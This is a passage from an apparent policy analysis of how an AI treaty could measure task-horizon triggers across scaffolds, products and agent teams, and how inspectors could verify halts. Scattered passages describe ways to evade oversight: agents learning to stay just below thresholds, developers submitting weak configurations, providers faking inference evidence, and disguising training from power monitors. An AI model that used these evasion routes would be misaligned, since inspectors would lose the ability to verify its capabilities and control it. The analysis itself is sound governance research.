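The measurement problems are harder to solve. Two laboratories would agree on the best scaffold only if they had tried the same ones, and testing each additional scaffold takes roughly a thousand more runs. Picking the highest score also favors lucky results. If seven scaffolds were equally good, the top one would score about two points above their average, given the run-to-run variation that Liu and Han report. That would lengthen the measured horizon by roughly 8 to 15%. Inspectors could remove this bias by rerunning the top scaffold and using only the new result.

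A laboratory could also withhold its best scaffold. Zhang and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a score should also publish a standard description of the scaffold, covering its tools, memory, retry rules, limits and checks. They concede that disclosure may not stop people from choosing scaffolds strategically. Inspectors could build strong scaffolds themselves, but doing this well would advance the capabilities they are meant to restrain. Publishing the results so that other parties could check them would also spread those capabilities.

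### A product as customers use it

Measuring a product avoids some of these disputes. An inspector or a rival state can buy access to it. Nobody has to decide where the model ends and the scaffold begins, or whether subagents make a system a team, because everything behind the interface counts. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol's "ultra" setting would include its four parallel agents.

But the most capable systems are often not products yet. The agents that translated Bun into Rust in May 2026 ran on a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not released, so a trigger that covered only products would have missed them. A developer could also use AI to speed up its own research without selling that AI, or offer customers a weaker configuration, with smaller limits and fewer subagents, and keep the full one inside the company.

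Products also change often, sometimes without a new name, so a measured horizon may describe a version that nobody runs any more. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every release. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and METR warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

A treaty could extend the definition to systems that a company uses internally. Inspectors would then depend on the developer for access and for an honest account of what it runs. METR's voluntary work already involves this kind of dependence, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report before METR could publish it. Inspectors would need legal powers that METR doesn't have, and with them they could just as well test the model in a scaffold of their own choosing. Product tests are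 probably most useful as an easy check that a laboratory's reported horizons aren't too low.

### The case for measuring teams

All the units so far assume that a dangerous capability will appear in one system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and calls this idea the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". In its small-scale example, one agent plans a financial report while others search for news, extract figures from company filings and run the calculations. The planner combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

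Tomašev and colleagues expect buyers to combine cheaper specialist agents because the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs. Standard protocols already let agents from different companies exchange messages and tools. General ability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that assigns the work.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) treats the start of coordination among agents as a phase transition, and concludes that an operator could trigger it just by improving how the agents route work and exchange messages. Tests of individual agents would not detect the change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

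Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can solve, which is close to a team horizon. They warn that agents will learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend that monitors keep the conditions for intervention secret and keep changing them. States could hardly sign a treaty with a secret trigger, but inspectors could keep the test tasks secret, as METR does with some of its own.

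The patchwork hypothesis rests on argument rather than experiment, and one of its premises has weakened. The paper cites horizons below three hours for most models as evidence that agents can't complete long tasks, but METR's estimate for the leading model reached about 12 hours within a few months. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) use mathematical derivations to argue that the variety of real-world tasks requires systems of agents, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet proved such systems better overall than single models.

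Other work suggests that teams will matter less as models improve. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents across several applications and found that the teams' advantage shrank with more capable models. Newer models handle long contexts, memory and tools better, which removes many of the reasons for building teams. *PACE* (2026) cites a result by Tran and Kiela that single agents match or beat groups that debate an answer when both use the same number of reasoning tokens.

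*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converts teams of agents into single agents. Each member's role becomes a "skill", a set of instructions that the single agent loads when needed. On three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and question answering, the single agents were about as accurate as the teams and used 54% fewer tokens. A developer could use the same conversion to avoid a clause that applied only to teams.

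But these benchmarks consist of short problems, and many of the comparisons use equal budgets. Neither condition fits a state or laboratory that spends freely on a project lasting months. Agents might also be generally capable as individuals and still form teams, as *AGIs as collectives* describes, with members that start out much alike and can each play any role. A test of one member would then reveal the general ability, and the team would mainly add scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that such groups may become more capable as they add agents and as those agents interact more densely, if they have enough computing power.

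For a treaty, the disagreement is over whether a single system would cross the trigger before a team became dangerous. On tasks of a few hours whose steps depend on one another, most teams have done worse than single systems. On broad projects such as the compiler and Bun, teams of agents did in days or weeks what a single agent would have needed months or longer to do. Because AI research contains both kinds of work, drafters can't safely leave teams out of the trigger, even though they are difficult to measure.

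### A team's horizon depends on what it may spend

Extra tokens eventually stop helping a scaffolded system, as METR found when it quadrupled Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code. A team's measured task horizon depends on the budget, the number of agents and the time allowed, and it may not level off.

With a fixed budget, adding agents leaves less for each of them. *PACE* gives a formula for the tokens that remain for each agent's turn when K agents communicate over T rounds:

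tokens per turn = (total budget − K × overhead per agent) / (K × T)

Each agent in a team has to process some text, such as instructions and the history of the discussion, before it can do any work. Suppose this overhead is 20,000 tokens per agent, the team's budget is 1 million tokens and the discussion lasts 10 rounds. Each agent would have 23,000 tokens per turn left for work in a team of four, and 4,250 in a team of sixteen. A small team might therefore have a longer horizon than a large one, and a developer could lower its official horizon by submitting a team of the wrong size.

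A larger budget, however, can lengthen the horizon almost without limit if the work splits cleanly. In the earlier example, agents with a 12-hour horizon, which complete a one-hour piece 12 times out of 13, could finish a project of 334 such pieces 82% of the time if they voted on each piece and required a three-vote lead. For a project ten times as long, they would need a four-vote lead to do about as well, and about 13 times as many tokens. On such work, a horizon trigger would in effect limit spending. On a chain of dependent steps that the agents can't do, the extra money might not lengthen the horizon at all.

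Time limits change the result too. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on tasks that involve controlling many robot arms, as a single agent and in three kinds of team. Given enough time, all four systems completed between 27 and 29 tasks. Within six hours, the teams completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. On the tasks with the largest teams, the median time was 22 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for a hierarchical team. An inspector who allowed a day or more per task would probably find little difference between the single agent and the teams, but one who allowed only six hours would find a large difference.

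Even "the same budget" can mean different things. Yang and Shi count the text that agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages, against one budget that the whole team shares. Liu and colleagues also count the text that agents read, which uses up more of a team's budget because its members read one another's messages. In *OpenCollab* (2026), a team's allowance is one agent's allowance times the number of agents, but a run ends when the agent that started it has used up its own share. In the configuration with the smallest allowance, 92% of runs ended that way.

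*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) counts all the tokens that agents read and write instead of limiting time, because a team can use more computing than a single agent in the same number of hours. But a token takes far more computing on a large model than on a small one, so two teams with equal token budgets may use very different amounts of computing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a long run may reflect mistakes rather than a difficult task, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

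The parties could agree on the number of tokens of each kind, the time limit and several team sizes, and count the best result. Measurements of a team's horizon would then be repeatable, but they would cover only teams that fit those terms.

### Is a month's work by sixteen people a one-month task?

A team's horizon also raises the question of which people to compare it with. Suppose sixteen people finish a project in one month, and one of them working alone would have taken ten months. The team finished sooner, but it spent some of its time on meetings and on fitting the parts together. The project could then count as:

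- 167 hours, the working time from start to finish
- 1,670 hours, the time one person would have needed
- 2,672 hours, the total labour of the sixteen people

The first figure is half the 334-hour trigger, the second is five times the trigger and the third is eight times. METR's idea of serial labour gives a fourth figure, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which could be a week or less. These gaps are much larger than those between the conventions METR already has to choose from. For example, METR estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean for human times would raise task lengths by about 25%.

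There is no natural size for a human team to compare with a team of a thousand agents, though a team comparison might seem fair because METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI. Timing human teams would also be extremely expensive. Two teams of sixteen on each of fifty one-month projects would take 1,600 months of skilled work, or 133 years.

The simplest solution is to keep timing one person working alone, however many agents the AI system contains. Teams and single agents are then measured on the same scale, so an inspector can see directly whether a team completes longer tasks. This leaves out projects that need several specialists, which no single person could do, and some of the remaining projects would take one person years. METR's rule would still exclude work that splits easily, so the treaty would have to count a team's speed on broad projects in some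 other way.

### Teams that mix several companies' models

A team can also combine models from different developers. This can improve performance, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tend to fail on different steps. One company's model might plan, another's might write code and an open model might check it. That team could cross 334 hours even if none of its models could do so alone, and each developer could then fairly claim to be under the limit.

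Inspectors couldn't test every combination of models in a team. With ten leading models and four roles, there are 10,000 ways to fill the roles, and at a thousand runs each a full test would take 10 million runs. Each new model would add combinations and could lengthen a team's horizon even if its other members stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a group of agents might hire people for narrow jobs it can't do itself, and its horizon would then depend partly on human skill.

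Testing a few strong combinations would catch the most obvious cases, but a developer could still hold back a better one or deliberately submit a weak one.

### The four units compared

A reference scaffold is the easiest unit to agree on, but it may increasingly understate what later models can do. An agent team covers the most capability, but it has no definite time horizon until the parties fix its size, budget and time limit.

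| Test | Model in a reference scaffold | Model in the best known scaffold | Named product | Agent team with a stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it catch AI that can take over AI research? | Partly: misses gains from better software and from teams | Yes for single systems, but may miss teams | Only after release, unless internal systems count too | Most fully, if the tasks include work that agents can share |
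| Do two laboratories get the same number? | Yes, within measurement error | Only if they try the same scaffolds | Yes, for the same version and settings | Only with the same budget, team size and time limit |
| Does the number stay valid after signing? | Yes for existing models, but the understatement may grow | No: it can rise without any training | No: products change often | No: better coordination or a new member can raise it |
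| How could a developer game it? | Train the model to suit a different scaffold | Withhold the best scaffold | Sell a weaker version and keep the strong one | Enter a weak team, or turn the team into a single agent with skills |
| What does it cost to measure? | About 1,000 runs per model | About 1,000 runs for each scaffold tried | About 1,000 runs, repeated after each update | The most: many team designs and budgets, and longer tasks |
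| Does it fire falsely? | Rarely, apart from the errors all units share | More often, if inspectors don't rerun the top scorer | Rarely, apart from the errors all units share | Often, if the budget is very large and the tasks split easily |

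## What would have to stop, and could inspectors check it?

When a trained model crosses a horizon trigger, a halt can require the developer to stop training it, keep its successors from customers and lock up its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. But there may be no training run to stop if the crossing results from new software or a new way of organizing agents.

### What each unit leaves to halt

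If the trigger measures a model in a reference scaffold, inspectors know that training caused any crossing of the threshold, barring measurement error. MIRI's draft treaty already lets them pause a training run and demand copies of the model, so this halt would need few new powers or procedures.

If a new scaffold lifts an existing model over the trigger, pausing the developer's training does not stop the system that crossed it. The scaffold is ordinary code, which anyone can copy in seconds and rewrite in hours, so halting it means restricting who may write such software. MIRI's draft, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), restricts research that contributes to frontier AI. The paper argues that inspectors can check this because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Far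 more people can write a scaffold, and software can now revise one automatically.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, but leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. A treaty could restrict scaffold work or allow it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the draft treaty, MIRI's Aaron Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. MIRI adds that the ban would be harder to verify if AI capable of AI research became widespread, and the two-month trigger is meant to detect that capability.

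If a team of already released models crosses the trigger, halting new training would not take any of them out of use. Scher says that banning large training runs while letting people run models suits a world in which nobody has trained a dangerous model, and that otherwise the line between what is banned and what is allowed has to be drawn elsewhere. The parties would have to redraw that line if a team crossed the trigger, even if each of its models seemed harmless when tested alone.

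### What could stop instead, and what users would lose

A halt on further training would affect ordinary users least at first, because they would keep the tools they have but lose later improvements, including cheaper models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage of chips for running models need not make everyday AI worse, because smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best. Those models also have to be trained, so a ban that didn't exempt smaller runs would block them too.

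Withdrawing a model from service stops every scaffold and team that depends on it, provided the developer hosts the model itself. It is also the most disruptive option for the public, since people who only ask the model questions would lose it along with those who run agents for days. A developer could instead keep the chat service and withdraw only the long-running agents, and most of the disruption would then fall on programmers and businesses.

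Most chatbot users would not notice a limit on how many agents may work together, but it would hurt broad projects. A limit of four agents would have stretched the 11-day conversion of Bun to nearly six months. Customers could evade the limit by opening several accounts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists identity checks on the customers of computing providers among the measures in existing treaty proposals, but to enforce this limit, the providers would also have to compare their records.

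The parties could also cap the computing spent on running models. Aguirre (2025), a physicist, proposes such a cap in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training an AI and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. The second limit is high for this purpose. By MIRI's estimates, a million dollars buys about 10^24 FLOP, or 280,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. At that price:

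- Aguirre's cap equals roughly 100,000 H100s running at once.
- The Bun conversion, at $165,000, used about 46,000 chip-hours, or some 175 H100s for 11 days.

The estimate is crude, and the true number of chips was probably lower, because list prices normally include a profit. But the cap would still have to be hundreds of times lower to restrain a team of that size. A cap that low would shut down ordinary services if it applied to a whole data centre, so it would have to apply to each customer or project. Inspectors would then need to know who is running what.

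### Identifying and testing a model

Weights are the easiest thing to inspect. An inspector can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights file a developer has declared, and any later change to the file produces a different hash. The inspector can then run that file on agreed tasks in an agreed scaffold.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the RAND policy institute, separates the job of confirming that declared computing was what the operator claimed from that of confirming that no undeclared computing took place. Progress on the first has been faster, at least for running models. *DiFR* (2025) describes a replay check in which an inspector sends a prompt to a service, runs the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model, and compares the answers. Within 300 tokens, the check can distinguish a model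 from a compressed version almost perfectly. It works today on models with public weights.

For closed models, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a proof that would let an outsider check, on an ordinary computer, that an answer fits a named model, without revealing the weights. The proof shows that somebody holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a related weakness in methods that compare a model's internal activity during a replay. A dishonest provider could produce text another way and compute matching evidence afterwards.

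None of these methods can rule out a second, undeclared model running on other hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to verify that any claim holds for every running copy of a model. Inspectors would need extensive access, and the developer would need security tight enough to prevent unrecorded copies from running anywhere.

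Agreement on test conditions is also at an early stage. Before the November 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US Treasury secretary said the two countries would use the talks to find ways to share methods of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In September, officials had discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating.

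### Following a scaffold or a team through its traffic

A developer can file a scaffold with the inspectorate as it files weights, and inspectors can hash both. But the developer can replace the scaffold an hour after the inspectors leave. With a tool such as Claude Code, the scaffold runs on the customer's own computer and only the model runs in the data centre, so an inspection of the data centre wouldn't find the scaffold.

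What the data centre does handle is the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes and gives the inspectors only the hashes. Later they can pick a hash and require the operator to produce the original data, which a separate secure facility would check against the declared work. They need not check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of k records includes at least one false record is

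1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check a sample of 3,200 have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was in total.

The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would monitor only the data centre's links to the outside, so a team of agents could work inside for weeks with one task going in and one finished program coming out. Inspectors would have to rely on the operator's account of what happened in between, and replay enough of it to show that the declared agents could have produced the result. Replaying millions of calls would take a lot of computing power, so inspectors would probably sample those too.

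### Telling training from running

Inspectors looking for hidden training have better physical evidence. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and lighter communication between chips about once a second, and this cycle shows in a data centre's power use. Serving customers produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes two readings a second. The most effective disguise they tried failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. They have not tested the method on a real data centre.

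In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to detect hidden training on real hardware, though only on one chip with a small model. He clamped a current sensor to the chip's power supply and made a reference recording of its normal declared work, which was answering requests and idling. Software then flagged anything that differed from the recording. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If an operator trains a model while inspectors are making the reference recording, the check can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

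Both methods are meant to detect training, so they suit a trigger on models but would probably be no help with teams. On the chips, an agent team and ten thousand separate chats are both a model answering requests. Scher also describes a proposal to slow the connections between groups of chips, which has the same limitation. Slower connections would make large training runs inefficient, because training moves huge amounts of data between groups, but they would hardly affect agents on a team, which mostly exchange text.

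Power readings are also a weak check on a computing cap. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham find that on power data alone, a cheating operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity. Close access and further restrictions on the operator reduce the worst case to about 6%.

Baker and colleagues judge that people will probably be able to circumvent chip-based and sensor-based checks until research advances substantially. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though labour-intensive and unable to run continuously. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready too, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. This makes them less useful for catching agent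 teams, because very few people may know what a team is doing. One engineer planned and supervised the Bun conversion.

Baker and colleagues also limit their scope to uses of thousands of chips over several months. Below that scale, the problem becomes finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need less computing, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become impractical. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 175 chips in the Bun estimate would draw less than a fiftieth of that. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because few companies make them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no publicly known owner.

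### Models anyone can download

Inspectors can easily test openly released weights because they need nobody's permission to run them in any scaffold they like. But anyone else can do the same, and the weights cannot be recalled, so a model that was below the trigger on the day of the halt can be put into a better scaffold years later.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for the lag in cybersecurity. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that were also true of Epoch's index, the general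 lag would be close to eight months.

If horizons double every three and a half months, as the two-month proposal assumes, and a closed model reaches the 334-hour trigger on the day the halt begins, an open model four months behind would have a horizon of about 150 hours, and one eight months behind would have about 70 hours. A new scaffold could bring the first open model to the trigger by raising its success on 150-hour tasks from 50% to about 61%, assuming its success curve has the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's. On the same assumption, the second model's success on 70-hour tasks would have to rise from 50% to about 72%. In the 2026 comparisons, gains as large as the first model would need appeared only when the weaker scaffold suited the model badly. But people would have years to look for improvements, and they could also use teams of agents.

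MIRI's draft would let people continue post-training existing models, up to a limit, which could add gains. The parties could ban new open releases well before the trigger, though this would burden researchers and small firms that run models on their own machines. A ban would not affect copies already in circulation, and the hardware needed to run them is getting cheaper. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card perform as well as the leading models within a year.

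### How many systems could inspectors test in a year?

METR takes at least one to two weeks per horizon evaluation. At that pace, a team of evaluators that did nothing else could complete at most 26 to 52 a year. METR's output is lower, partly because it also does other research. Its chart gained about 17 models in the year to May 2026, and it lists nine evaluation reports for 2025 and two for 2026 as of late November.

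The table assumes ten leading models and one evaluation for each system:

| What inspectors test | Evaluations | Time for one crew | Time for ten crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in one reference scaffold | 10 | 10–20 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Each model in five scaffolds | 50 | 1–2 years | 5–10 weeks |
| Single-model teams: five scaffolds, three team sizes, two token budgets | 300 | 6–12 years | 30–60 weeks |
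| Mixed teams: any model in each of four roles | 10,000 | 190–380 years | 19–38 years |

These times are probably too short for a two-month trigger. Most of METR's current tasks are at most a few hours long. Even at five times human speed, an agent would need almost three days for a 334-hour task, so rerunning a failed batch would take inspectors days instead of hours. Inspectors would also have to start again whenever a developer changed the model and, under any unit except the reference scaffold, whenever a better scaffold appeared.

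One crew could test all ten models in a reference scaffold and have time left for 16 to 42 more evaluations that year. It could use those on the strongest scaffolds and a few agent teams, choosing the ones that seemed most likely to cross the trigger.

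## How could a treaty be written so that splitting the work does not avoid the trigger?

A developer can openly avoid a badly worded horizon trigger by putting the extra ability into software or a team that the trigger doesn't count. Nuclear arms negotiators had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers just as engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile. Later treaties solved this with counting rules, and some of those rules would also work for AI.

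### From counting launchers to counting warheads

The SALT I agreements of May 1972 limited the United States to 1,054 land-based missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreements set no limit on warheads, so both countries could enlarge their forces by fitting MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets.

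American officials knew this when they signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a US briefing paper from the same month, forecast that MIRVs would double the effective size of the Minuteman missile force, from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so it gave up little by freezing them. By September 1990 it had 1,000 land-based missiles, slightly fewer than in 1972, but they carried 2,450 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. A chapter of *Diverting the Arms Race*, a history of the talks, calls the episode "the MIRV mistake". The two countries together added 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I, according to *Easing The Tensions*.

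A country may therefore favor a unit of measurement because it would not cover that country's own plans. For example, a country that is good at organizing agents, or has plenty of chips to run them on, would have a reason to prefer a treaty that measures only models.

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but which never entered into force, counted missile launchers by type. Once a party had tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it held (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). All the launchers in two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, also counted toward the MIRV limit.

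The 1991 START I treaty (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*) limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It counted warheads by attribution, meaning that every missile of a type counted as carrying the same agreed number, such as three for a Minuteman III and ten for a Peacekeeper. A new type counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had ever flight-tested on it, and simulated releases during a test counted toward that number.

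The parties also guarded against a missile that could carry more warheads than its owner had tested. For many new types, the number of warheads counted couldn't be lower than 40% of the weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of its lightest tested warhead and rounded down. If a missile could throw 4,000 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighed 300, 40% of the throwable weight was 1,600 kilograms, or 5.3 warheads. The missile therefore counted as having at least five, even if its owner had tested it with only two.

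The attributed numbers were negotiated approximations. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* acknowledges that this could be fewer than the bomber carried. The 2010 successor, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START), instead limits the number of "warheads on deployed ICBMs" and submarine missiles. It counts the warheads mounted on each missile, so checking the count requires looking at individual missiles.

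An AI treaty would do better to assign each model a task horizon that applies however anyone runs it. Inspectors can't see which scaffold or agent team a developer is running at a given hour, but they can identify a model by its weights.

### Where the comparison with missiles fails

The 40% rule works because physics limits how much a missile can lift. An inspector can't calculate from a model's weights how long a task the model could complete with better software, so a treaty has to rely on a guess about future scaffolds.

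Changing a missile also takes time and leaves evidence. Under SALT II, a missile generally counted as a new type if its length, diameter or weight differed from earlier missiles by more than 5%. A few lines of scaffold code can matter more than that. Liu and Han found that one missing prompt had apparently lowered a model's score by 8 to 9 points. A laboratory can also test a new scaffold indoors, where satellites can't see it.

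A treaty can't calculate a team's horizon by adding up its members' horizons, the way it can add up the warheads on missiles. Two agents with 12-hour horizons may do no better than one on a task whose steps depend on one another, so someone has to run the team to measure its horizon.

START I also let a party lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile. If it removed more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. Nobody can destroy a published scaffold, so a model's attributed horizon could only go up.

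### What AI laws and company policies count

AI laws mostly set thresholds for individual models, based on the computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act separates models from systems. Under one of its recitals, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need further components, such as a user interface. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold and may consider, among other criteria, "the tools it has access to". This is probably the closest the Act comes to taking a scaffold into account when classifying a model.

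The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would not create a new model under this test.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, but a scaffold adds nothing to it. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, used the same figure along with a minimum training cost. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That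 rule accounted for capability passed from one model to another, but not for capability that came from outside the weights. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Proposed treaties also base their triggers on training. MIRI's draft on If Anyone Builds It applies its computing limits to individual training runs, though the secretariat may change those limits later. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a treaty in which crossing a computing threshold triggers audits of models and of developers' security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. These audits could include scaffolds and teams, but only for models that cross the computing threshold.

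The companies' own policies come closer to what a horizon trigger needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, and treats the results as a lower bound because scaffolds keep improving. It still assigns the results to a model. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) named Astra as the upcoming model that might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Assigning the results to a model is close to START I's method, in which tests of particular configurations set a number for the whole type.

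Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to assessing a model again once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities had built up, even if the model itself had hardly changed. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organized around published risk reports and outside review of them. A company can rewrite its own policy, but a treaty couldn't let a party rewrite its obligations.

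### One model and nine clauses

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 125 hours in the reference scaffold and 250 hours in the best scaffold inspectors know of. A team of its copies then finishes a project that would take one skilled person 334 hours, or two working months, which is exactly the length of the proposed trigger. Whether a halt begins depends on the clause:

| Clause | What inspectors compare | Does it fire? |
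|---|---|---|
| Horizon in the reference scaffold | 125 hours with 334 | No |
| Highest horizon of any single scaffolded system | 250 hours with 334 | No |
| The same, using the top of a twofold error range | 500 hours with 334 | Yes |
| Highest horizon of any system, with a team counted as one system | The team's horizon, so far unmeasured, with 334 | Not until inspectors test the team |
| Reference scaffold with a twofold margin | 125 hours with 167 | No |
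| Reference scaffold with a fourfold margin | 125 hours with 83.5 | Yes |
| Re-testing after a better scaffold appears | The new best horizon with 334 | Only if success on 250-hour tasks rises by 4 to 7 points |
| Any one completed two-month project | One project with one | Yes |
| Half of ten two-month projects | One success with the five required | Not yet |

### The highest horizon anyone has shown

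The clause closest to START I's rule for new missiles would read, "A model's horizon is the highest that inspectors have confirmed for any configuration containing it." Under this wording, a developer would gain nothing by training its model to suit an unusual scaffold or by selling a weak version. The developer's internal runs should count along with official tests, as the simulated warhead releases did. Inspectors would have to reproduce a result before it counted, since a rival could otherwise publish an inflated one.

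The rule weakens a developer's incentive to look for better scaffolds. That may suit a treaty meant to slow AI development, but it also leaves everyone less sure of what existing models can do. A programmer outside the company could later quickly find a scaffold that the developer had avoided looking for.

In the example, the clause doesn't fire because 250 is less than 334. But given the twofold error range around METR's estimates, there is about one chance in five that the true horizon is already above 334 hours. A clause that used the top of the range would fire, but it would sometimes halt a model whose true horizon was well under the trigger. It would also give developers a reason to allow more thorough tests, which would narrow the range and so lower its top.

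### Agents under common control

To count a team of agents as one system, a treaty has to define which agents belong to the team. It could use this clause: "Agents count as one system if they contribute to the same result and one person or organization starts, pays for or directs them." The number of models and the software connecting them would make no difference.

This removes the need to decide where a scaffolded system ends and a team begins. Triframe, METR's scaffold that runs several copies of a model at each step, would count as one system, and so would GPT-5.6 with its subagents. In Carlini's compiler project no agent was in charge, but Carlini launched all 16, so they would count together. Agents that a customer spread over several accounts would also count together, although inspectors would still have to link the accounts to that customer.

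The wording refers to a shared result because agents can cooperate without being told to. A developer that runs a thousand agents in supposedly separate sessions would be responsible for what they achieved together.

The clause is weakest where control is spread out. If a hundred companies' agents buy services from one another and together complete a project that no company planned, nobody started or directed the whole. Tomašev and colleagues expect general ability to emerge in markets of this kind. Drafters could count everyone who knowingly contributes, but that might cover the developers of any widely used open software.

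When a team combines models from different companies, the treaty has to specify who must halt. If one company's model plans, another's writes code and a third company runs the team, the third company controls the system and could be required to stop running it. Halting training at the other two would be harder to justify, since either model might be easy to replace. Inspectors could test this by replacing a model with each available substitute. If the team fell below the trigger every time, the original team's horizon would also count as that model's horizon.

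Even if the treaty counts the team as one system, the example doesn't show whether the team meets the trigger. One finished project doesn't establish a 50% horizon, and METR's tasks leave out most of the work that teams do best. The clause lets inspectors test the team, but the test needs tasks that a team can divide.

### How much may the system spend?

The parties could link a team's budget to the human labour that the team replaces. By Sumner's figures, the Bun conversion cost about $27.50 in computing for each hour of human work. If the treaty allowed $100 of computing for each human hour, a 334-hour project would have a budget of $33,400.

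A limit in dollars would allow more computing every year as computing got cheaper. At the price MIRI assumes, $33,400 buys about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a limit stated in FLOP would still allow the same amount of computing in 2030. Models and scaffolds would do more with that computing as they became more efficient, and the horizon is supposed to reflect those gains.

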